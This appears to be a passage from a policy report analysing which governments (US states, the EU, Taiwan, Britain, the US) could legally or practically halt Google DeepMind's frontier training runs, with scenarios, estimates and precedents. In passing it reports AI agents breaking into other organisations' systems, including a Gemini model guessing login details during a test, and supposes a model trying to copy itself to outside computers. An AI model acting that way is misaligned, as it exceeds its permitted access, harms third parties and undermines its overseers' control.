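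The proposals of 2026 were narrower. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the state laws that already regulated frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have blocked new state duties only on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the act's targets. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws.

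By December the politics had changed. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. No existing federal statute overrides them either.

Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act might have left states free to create a shutdown power, because that was not one of the three areas it covered. It also would have left in place general laws that do not single out AI developers. Anthropic's draft was stricter and, according to Hashim, would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

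### The states with the data centres

The four states that host the seven measured sites have more practical power over a training run than New York or Illinois, because they control what the buildings need to operate.

| State | Share of computing at the seven sites | Who supplies the electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 31% | AEP Ohio, a private company under state regulation |
| Oklahoma | 30% | Probably the Grand River Dam Authority, a state agency |
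| Nebraska | 23% | Public utilities in Omaha and Lincoln |
| Iowa | 16% | MidAmerican Energy, a private company under state regulation |

In Oklahoma and Nebraska, public bodies own the utilities, and the legislatures could change the law on whom those utilities serve. Without a new law, a utility that cut off a paying customer over what its computers were calculating would probably break its contract and its duty to treat customers fairly. In Ohio and Iowa, state commissions regulate private utilities, but their job is to set fair rates and keep service reliable, and their cases usually take months.

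States find it much easier to refuse new connections. In 2023 AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio because it lacked transmission capacity. The pause lasted more than two years, while existing data centres kept running. Texas went further in 2025 with a law requiring large new data centres to have equipment for cutting their power when the grid is close to failing. A host state could copy that law and also allow power cuts in an AI emergency.

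In 2025 Google reported that it had cut, on request, the electricity used by machine learning in Omaha during three periods of strain on the grid the year before. Those cuts were voluntary and temporary, and Google could move the work to another time or place. A forced disconnection would not stop the work immediately, because large data centres have backup generators and can run on them for as long as they can get fuel.

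Cutting off water is a less reliable way to stop a site. Google's data centres in Council Bluffs use about a billion gallons a year, mostly for cooling, and would have to slow down or stop if the city's supply ended. But data centres with other cooling systems need far less water. Building permits matter mainly before a building opens. Officials could delay the planned site at Cedar Rapids, but they could close a finished one only if it broke fire, pollution or safety rules.

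A governor's emergency powers are the fastest option. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governors and state health officials closed thousands of businesses within days. Iowa's law covers man-made disasters and lets the governor declare an emergency for 30 days at a time. In Ohio, the legislature can end a governor's emergency after 30 days. A governor could plausibly close a data centre if a Gemini model running there were attacking hospitals. Closing one on the grounds that the next model might be dangerous would be much harder to justify, and Google would immediately challenge the closure in court.

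### Could one state stop a run spread over several?

One state could interrupt such a run but probably not end it. If Ohio closed both its sites, Google would probably lose only hours or days before it restarted the run elsewhere. Even the sites around Omaha are split between two states, because Council Bluffs is across the river in Iowa. All four states together could close all seven sites, but Google probably has more than half its chips in other places.

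The Constitution also limits a state's power outside its borders. Iowa can regulate a building in Council Bluffs, but courts would almost certainly strike down an Iowa order to stop training in Oklahoma. A state can still pass a law with large effects elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. An Ohio safety order that treated local and outside companies alike would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, at least until Congress passed a law overriding it.

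A president who wanted the run to continue could act without Congress. Valid federal orders override state ones, and the Defense Production Act would let the president require Google to put defence work first at the site. The energy secretary can also order power companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency. The Trump administration used that power in 2025 to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates. It is doubtful that the power extends to reconnecting a single customer, but a state utility would be reluctant to test that by refusing an order.

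California may have the best chance of stopping a training run spread across several states because Pichai and Kavukcuoglu work there, though it has none of the seven sites. Its attorney general could ask a state court to treat the training of a dangerous model as a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community. A court with authority over Google can order it to stop an activity in other states too, and can punish executives who disobey. No court seems to have halted AI training this way, and a judge would want strong evidence of danger to people in California. The chance of success is probably below one in ten without a visible disaster.

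## Could the European Union or a chip-making country stop it?

Neither could stop Google DeepMind's frontier work within weeks. The European Union can keep a Gemini model off its market and fine Google billions of dollars, but its AI law gives it little authority over unreleased models. Taiwan could cut off the supply of new TPUs, but those already installed in Ohio and Iowa would keep running.

### What the European Commission can order

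The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and Google's largest models surely exceed it. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

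Under the original *Article 113* of the Act, the developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. A few days before that power took effect, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, so the Commission has had its powers over Gemini since 2 August 2026.

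The mildest of these is to request documents and information, under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. *Article 92* in the same edition lets the AI Office test a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the company's answers are not enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access testers can demand, including the weights, the computers that host the model, and anything Google's own employees can use. The Commission can also make Google turn off logging that would show what the testers did.

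Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is formally a request, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that ignores it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue is $10.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

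Fines take time, because the Commission must first send Google its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it has initial evidence that the company broke the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. But the Act's Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so Google could argue in court that the Commission had no right to give itself this power.

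In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also gave the AI Office direct authority over products that a company builds on its own model, such as the Gemini app. Officials investigating these products can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also fine the company for each day it disobeys, apparently up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover, or about $48 million for Alphabet. The closest they can come to closing a data centre is sealing premises, which they can do only in the EU and only for as long as an inspection requires.

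### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* listed cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

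The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, said that the two companies had volunteered documents, which officials found insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to these incidents.

Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. A Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details.

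The Commission is short of people to investigate all this. The whole unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Would the Act cover training and internal use?

Google cannot avoid the Act just by training in Iowa, because *Article 2* covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But the same article excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and the European Commission's official guide, *Scope and objectives*, confirms this. The Commission therefore has no clear power to stop a training run anywhere.

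As an exception, the Act does cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a Gemini model that breaks into real companies is being tested in the real world. Google would reply that it meant to run the test in a closed environment and that an accident does not change what kind of test it was. Even if the Commission won, it would gain authority over that test but not over the training that came before it.

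The EU's code of practice, which Google signed in 2025, goes further than the Act's exclusion suggests. Companies that sign it promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing the model only if those risks are acceptable. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) separates these duties, which concern models the Act already covers, from the harder problem of models that a company only uses itself. If Google trained a model recklessly and then sold it in Europe, the Commission could probably hold the recklessness against it. That might make Google more careful, but only with models it plans to sell there.

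Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act covers purely internal use. One argument for coverage is that a company puts a system into service when it supplies it for its "own use in the Union". The Act might therefore apply if engineers at Google DeepMind's French office used an unreleased Gemini to write training code. The Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might even apply if colleagues in California ran the model and sent the code to France.

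Google could answer that its engineers were still doing research and development before release, which the Act exempts. The Act's separate exemption for models developed and used solely for science would be harder to claim, because Gemini is a commercial product. Pistillo concludes that, apart from that scientific exemption, the Act arguably covers internal use, but not the research and development that come before it. So even on a reading that favours the Commission, the training run itself would be exempt.

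Officials seem to understand why internal use matters. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office briefed its advisory forum in November on the automation of AI research, among other subjects. But Google could avoid the dispute by cutting off its EU offices from unreleased models. Most of the division's staff work in the United States and Britain, so this would disrupt its work far less than losing London would.

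There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that the EU's courts would uphold an order restricting internal use inside the EU, and probably less than a one-in-twenty chance that they would uphold one against a training run in Iowa.

### What Google would lose by leaving

The European Commission could have more influence through Google's revenue in Europe than through its legal powers. Alphabet's 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa was about $102 billion, or 29 percent of its total. Alphabet doesn't publish a figure for the EU alone, but if the EU accounted for two thirds of that, its share was about $68 billion. Google would probably pause a model rather than lose that revenue.

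But the AI Act would not force that choice. If the Commission made Google withdraw Gemini, Google would keep its advertising business but lose Gemini subscriptions, some cloud customers, and AI features in its other products. If a tenth of its EU revenue depended on Gemini, the loss would be about $7 billion a year, or 2 percent of Alphabet's total revenue. The tenth is a guess, and the true share must be growing as Google builds Gemini into more of what it sells.

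Google has kept a model out of the EU before. In May 2023 it opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to most of the world, but it delayed the EU launch until July after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. It kept improving the chatbot in the meantime. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that delaying a release is a fairly common response.

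Leaving would also weaken the Commission's authority, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only if a company puts those models on the EU market. The Commission could still fine Google for earlier breaches, usually within five years, and collect the money from its European subsidiaries, but it would already have used its main threat.

A bargain is more promising, because Article 93 lets a company offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk and lets the Commission make them binding. Google could in theory promise to pause frontier training everywhere in return for keeping its European customers. It would do so only if it valued those customers more than its position against OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission would have no inspectors at Google's data centers in Iowa to check compliance.

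### How a TPU gets made

Google designs its TPUs mainly in the United States, with help from the American chip company Broadcom and, more recently, from MediaTek in Taiwan. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, which takes about three months. The chip must then be joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Each Ironwood TPU has 192 gigabytes of this memory. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

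TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that do this, and it sold 44 of them in 2024.

All three foreign governments can restrict exports. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell these machines to China. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute and suspended them within days. The table gives rough guesses at how soon a ban would affect Google.

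| Country | What it supplies | First effect of a ban | Time before Google noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing and assembly with memory | Almost no new TPUs | 2 to 4 months |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Fewer finished TPUs | 3 to 6 months |
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet machines | Slower expansion at TSMC | At least a year |

The Dutch could act faster by also withholding spare parts and maintenance. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Disabling them would halt advanced chip production worldwide, but TPUs already installed in Ohio would keep running.

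### Why the installed chips would keep running

TPUs already in Ohio need electricity, cooling and Google's software, none of which come from Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. A supply ban would stop Google from adding chips and, once it ran out of spares, from replacing broken ones.

Chips fail too slowly to stop the work. During a 54-day training run described in 2024, Meta recorded 220 faults in chips or their memory among 16,384 Nvidia chips, a rate of about 9 percent a year. Some of those chips were probably repairable. Even if TPUs failed permanently at that rate and Google replaced none of them, its seven measured American sites would fall from 2.1 million H100-equivalents to about 1.9 million after a year, and would take more than seven years to lose half.

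### How long would a ban delay Google?

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it receives, but Epoch AI's projections for Google's sites allow a rough estimate. They imply that computing capacity at those sites will grow from 2.1 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026 to about 3.7 million at the end of 2027, or by roughly 105,000 a month.

Suppose Taiwan bans all chip exports to Google throughout 2027, and Google has three months' supply already outside Taiwan. Google would miss nine months of growth, or about 940,000 H100-equivalents. It would end the year with about 2.8 million, a quarter less than planned but a third more than it has now.

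The delay to its models would probably be shorter than nine months. Google could move chips from serving customers to training, or rent Nvidia chips from other companies. It could also use AI to make its models run faster on the chips it has. The next version of Gemini might not be late at all, but a 2028 version that needed a much larger cluster might be several months late. A five-year ban would be far more serious, especially if Google's rivals could still buy new chips.

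Taiwan is very unlikely to try this against American wishes, because it depends on American weapons and political support against China. South Korea also relies on the United States for its defence. The US government could retaliate through export controls, since TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all need American equipment. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, where a president could use the Defense Production Act to put Google's orders first. The chance that any of the three countries cuts off Google in 2027 without American agreement is probably below 1 percent.

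## What would happen if only one government gave the order?

A British order to halt would slow work on Gemini, while an American one could stop it for as long as the order stayed in force. In both scenarios, the order arrives without warning on a Monday in early 2027, while Google is partway through a training run spread over Iowa and Ohio. Google obeys wherever disobeying could send its employees to prison, but uses every lawful workaround. OpenAI and Anthropic carry on in the United States. Courts leave the order alone at first, though that is a generous assumption for an American order.

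### Britain forbids the work and the United States does not

If ministers made an emergency regulation forbidding anyone in Britain to carry out or assist frontier training, or to connect to a foreign computer for that purpose, Google's lawyers would quickly tell the London staff to stop, and administrators in California would suspend their access to the American clusters. Google would lose perhaps a quarter to a third of the division's labour, but engineers in Mountain View would continue the training run. Other teams would get the chips London had been using for experiments that same day.

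The ban on assisting would disrupt Google more on the first day than a strike would. A London engineer who phones a colleague in California to explain a half-finished training method might be committing an offence, so Google would have to rely on the code, logs and documents already in its shared systems. With a week's notice, the London teams could explain most of what matters, so a government that wanted the halt to disrupt Google's work would give no notice.

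Over the first month, Pichai can reassign every London project without asking the directors of the English company. Google has recently made similar changes. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reported that on 6 August, the day after Hassabis changed jobs, staff learned that some teams were moving out of DeepMind and into the main part of Google. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes an engineer who said Google's usual answer to failure was "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Some staff have already relocated. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important part of the coding work, moved from Britain to California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

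Other staff could follow during the year. The American L-1 visa lets a company transfer managers and specialists who have worked for it abroad for at least a year, and it has no annual quota. EU citizens in London could work from the Paris office without a visa. Once abroad, they would be outside a regulation that applies only on British soil. Emergency regulations can restrict movement, but a court would be very unlikely to let ministers use them to stop engineers from moving abroad for work. Many would stay because of their families. If a quarter left, that would be 300 to 600 people.

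A rough calculation shows what all this would cost Google. Suppose frontier work slows by 30 percent on the first day, is still 10 percent below its normal pace after six months, and is 5 percent below after a year, with steady recovery in between. The work lost is the average shortfall multiplied by the time:

- first six months: (30% + 10%) ÷ 2 × 6 months = 1.2 months
- second six months: (10% + 5%) ÷ 2 × 6 months = 0.45 months

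In total, a year-long British ban would delay Gemini by 1.65 months, or about seven weeks. If the shortfall started at 20 percent and vanished within six months, the delay would be under three weeks. If it started at 40 percent and was still 25 percent after six months and 20 percent after a year, the delay would be a little over three months.

Some evidence suggests that London's researchers are much harder to replace than this implies. An engineer told Nolan that Google was paying some staff large bonuses to stay, which a company doesn't do for people it can easily replace. The Straits Times reported that after the 2023 merger, researchers went on working on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. Some of what the London researchers know may therefore never have reached California.

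Even if Google permanently lost a third of its pace, a year's work would take 18 months, which is a serious delay but not a stop. Stopping work in London would halt everything only if all the other teams were waiting for some piece of it, and even then Google could probably fall back on the methods it used for the previous model.

### The United States closes the American sites and Britain does nothing

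Suppose instead that Washington forbids frontier work at Google's American data centres but not elsewhere. The training run in Iowa and Ohio would stop. To continue it abroad, Google would need a saved copy of the half-trained model outside the country. That copy is larger than the finished weights because the training software keeps several extra numbers for every weight. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would take up 16 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit link could move in about three and a half hours. Google could therefore continue the run if it had a few hours' warning or already kept backups overseas.

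Google would then need chips. The TPUs that Google Cloud rents out abroad are all older than Ironwood. Google does not publish how many TPUs it keeps abroad for its own use, so any total is a guess. If Google has about 4 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of them are abroad, and it can free half of those for Gemini, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents to work with.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1 million to 2.5 million. By this estimate, the division would be left with about an eighth of the computing capacity it had a year earlier. A training run that used to need three months would then need two years.

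The remaining chips would also be scattered over several continents and belong to different generations. Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's method for training across distant sites, could combine them in principle, but Google has not shown that it works for a model of frontier size. So Google probably couldn't continue a frontier run. It could still train models like those at the frontier a year or two ago, and run the small experiments that researchers use to find methods for the next large run.

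Serving a finished model abroad would be much easier. Google Cloud lists 11 countries outside the United States, including Britain, India and Japan, where it can keep the processing for at least some Gemini models. London staff could keep using the newest model for AI research if one of these foreign sites had its weights. Otherwise, they would have to use an older model.

Some copies of Gemini run outside Google's buildings. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users of a service that puts Gemini in customers' own data centres, with or without an outside connection. Google also plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners operate. According to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), these partners could keep the system running for 12 months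 after losing contact with Google, and could refuse its updates. Google has not given a launch date. Copies like these could keep running for months after an American order, though a telecoms company could not use one to train the next Gemini.

An order aimed at buildings would leave gaps inside America too. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its computing to Google, so Google might continue the work in SpaceX's data centres. Google's Californian staff could also log in to TPUs in the Netherlands. Washington could close both gaps by addressing the order to Google LLC and its affiliates, wherever they operate. Kavukcuoglu would then have to stop work at the foreign sites as well, and staff in London would have no computing they could lawfully connect to.

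The narrow order would weaken over time. Koley (2026), in *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*, puts the initial construction phase for new Finnish facilities in 2027 and 2028. Google's largest planned AI site outside the United States is in India. It should open in July 2028 with 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to CRN Asia's *Google invests $15B in new AI Hub in India*. At the density Epoch AI estimates for Lincoln, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, minus the share of power used for cooling. Neither project would allow Google to continue a training run halted in 2027, but by 2029 Google might be able to do frontier training without its American sites.

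### What if a court suspends the American order?

Under present law, an American judge might well suspend an order to stop domestic training. How much the suspension matters would depend on how long the judge takes to issue it.

An American order halting work worldwide would delay Google by roughly a week for each week it was in force, or somewhat less because researchers could still plan and write. A year-long British ban would delay Google by about seven weeks, so an American order would need to last only about that long to cause the same delay. Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted slightly longer than seven weeks, and Trump's tariffs lasted far longer.

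But a judge could block the American order within two weeks. Google would then restart the run from a saved copy, having lost two or three weeks, and the British ban would have been the more effective of the two. This is the best argument against assuming that American power over the data centres is enough to stop the work.

### Britain forbids the work and Washington demands it

The US government has a reason to want the work to continue. In April 2026, as Nolan reported, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Suppose the president responds to the British ban by using the Defense Production Act to order the next version of Gemini for the military, with a delivery date.

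If Britain forbade people in London to do the work while Washington required Google to get it done, Google could probably obey both at first by moving the work to California. The orders would conflict only if Britain told Google to stop everywhere, or if Washington insisted on using the London staff, perhaps because one team there understood something nobody else did.

If they did conflict, Google would have to compare what each government could do to it.

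| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 to 2,500 staff, and Hassabis | Probably most of the other staff, including Pichai and Kavukcuoglu |
| Property | Mainly Platform 37 and Waltham Cross | Seven measured sites that cost $37 billion to $97 billion in total, and many others |
| Alphabet's 2024 revenue | Perhaps $21 billion to $31 billion | $170 billion |

The British revenue figure is an estimate because Alphabet no longer reports one separately. In 2016, it reported $7.8 billion for Britain, about 9 percent of its total. The range assumes that Britain's share is now between 6 and 9 percent.

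Disobeying the American government would harm Alphabet more than disobeying the British one. An American court could punish executives who refused to comply, and the government has many other ways to hurt the company. For an engineer in King's Cross, the British order matters more, because British police could make an arrest there and American officials could not. Pichai could decide to defy the British order and still find nobody in Platform 37 willing to risk prison for him.

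American law might also excuse Google for not using the London staff. Under the doctrine of foreign state compulsion, described in Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion*, an American court may excuse a breach of American law, or reduce the penalty, if foreign law forced the company to commit it. The company must generally face a severe penalty abroad and have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. In a 1958 case, the Supreme Court accepted the risk of criminal prosecution as a weighty excuse for a Swiss company that had not handed over documents.

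In 1992, an appeals court refused to excuse a Chinese company from a similar demand. The company had fought the demand for months before mentioning Chinese law, and then had not asked its government for permission to comply. Google's lawyers would therefore ask British ministers for an exemption on the first day and keep a record of the refusal.

The defence of foreign sovereign compulsion is not guaranteed. *The Restatement and Foreign Sovereign Compulsion*, by Wallace and Griffin, explains that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, once said that a state generally may not require people to do things abroad that their own country forbids. Transnational Litigation Blog, relying on the current edition, says that international law imposes no general duty to excuse people in that position. Courts are also unlikely to allow the defence under a statute that Congress wrote to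 counteract foreign laws.

The closest precedent is a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, with the governments' roles reversed. On 18 June 1982, Ronald Reagan extended an American ban on pipeline equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to anyone else operating under an American export licence (Nephew, 2019, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*). European companies began to comply. In August, Britain's trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used a 1980 Act that is still in force to order British companies not to comply (The Christian Science Monitor, *British companies ordered to ignore US pipeline ban*). France threatened to requisition the plant of Dresser-France, a Dallas company's subsidiary.

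In 1982, a British company shipped turbines for a Soviet pipeline despite US sanctions. The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982) described a Soviet freighter leaving Glasgow on 9 September with six turbines that the John Brown engineering company had built with General Electric rotors and blades. The US government restricted American trade with the companies that defied the sanctions, but members of Congress objected, and Reagan dropped the pipeline sanctions on 13 November, after 148 days.

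The companies were at first inclined to obey the government with the larger market, but they ended up obeying the governments that controlled the factories. Google would probably obey Britain inside Platform 37 for the same reason. However, Britain had the finished turbines on its soil in 1982, whereas today it has the engineers but most of the computers are in America.

Washington would also find it awkward to punish Britain, because cutting off DeepMind's London office from Gemini's code and weights would enforce the British ban better than British inspectors could. Washington would more likely threaten trade penalties or restrict Britain's access to American AI models. After a year, the dispute might fade, because Google would have moved most of the disputed work by then.

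### Both governments order a halt

If the US government ordered Google to stop DeepMind's frontier work worldwide and Britain banned it on British soil, at least 95 percent of that work would probably stop on the first day. The British ban would add very little at first, because Google would already have told its London staff to stop under the American order.

The British ban would become more useful if an American court later narrowed the US order to sites on American soil. It would make it a crime for Google to get around the narrowed order by gathering its researchers in London and connecting them to whatever chips it had abroad. The ban would also rule out a repeat of 1982, when British ministers told companies to ignore Washington.

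The British ban could also apply to people who leave Google. David Silver, a prominent DeepMind researcher in London, left earlier in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital, according to The Straits Times. A British regulation that applied to anyone in the country would bind this British start-up if its training runs were large enough, whereas an American order naming Google would not.

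If only Britain gave the order, Google could move London's projects to California. An American order would close off that option, so the work would end instead of moving. Each order would also partly back up the other, but the American one would be the stronger backup. If Parliament refused to renew the British regulations after a month, the American order would still keep nearly all the work stopped. But Google could resume most of its work if an American judge suspended the worldwide order, even with London closed.

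By the end of the year, the greatest pressure would probably come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be hiring Google's researchers in California and releasing better models. Google's shareholders would be asking why only Google had to stop. A joint halt could stop Google DeepMind's frontier work for a year, but other companies would continue theirs.

### Which parts could each government stop?

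The table assumes that each order survives in court and that Washington addresses Google as a company, not just its American buildings.

| Part of Google DeepMind's work | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Not reach: Pichai and Kavukcuoglu are in California | Stop |
| Staff | Delay: it can stop work in London, but Google can reassign it | Stop, including London staff, by making Google cut off their access |
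| Weights and code | Not reach, apart from copies in Britain | Delay: it can lock up the copies it finds, but may miss some |
| Data centres | Not reach, apart from those in Britain | Stop |
| Access to Gemini | Stop in Britain, not reach elsewhere | Stop, apart from isolated copies that customers run |

The American column describes a power that the US government does not yet clearly have, though a statute like the FRONTIER Act would make that power more realistic for a particular dangerous model.

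### Would Google comply voluntarily, or lobby its way out?

Google might stop more than the law required. If British testers found that a model had tried to copy itself to outside computers, Google's own engineers would presumably be alarmed too, and there is perhaps an even chance that Pichai would pause that model's training in Iowa without waiting for an American order. But unless its rivals paused too, the chance that Google would give up all frontier training for a year to satisfy Britain is probably below 5 percent.

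The company has been pushing hard in the other direction. In April, Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster, The Business Times reported. The Straits Times put Google's planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $205 billion, or about $560 million a day, much of it to support AI. Staff have had little success in restraining the company. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon deal, according to Nolan, and an AI safety researcher resigned after months of internal advocacy achieved nothing.

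Lobbying is more likely to weaken a halt. Before each monthly vote to renew the British regulations, Google could tell MPs, largely accurately, that the ban was sending jobs to California while Gemini kept improving. In Washington, Google would need to persuade only the president, who could withdraw an order at any time.

Google might not need a full repeal. It could ask for an exemption for safety research, which ministers would find hard to refuse because they would want somebody to work out what was wrong with the model. But safety researchers have to run frontier models, modify them, and sometimes train them further to see what they can do. A loosely written exemption could let much of the London work resume under the label of safety research, and ministers would need their own experts to tell the two apart.
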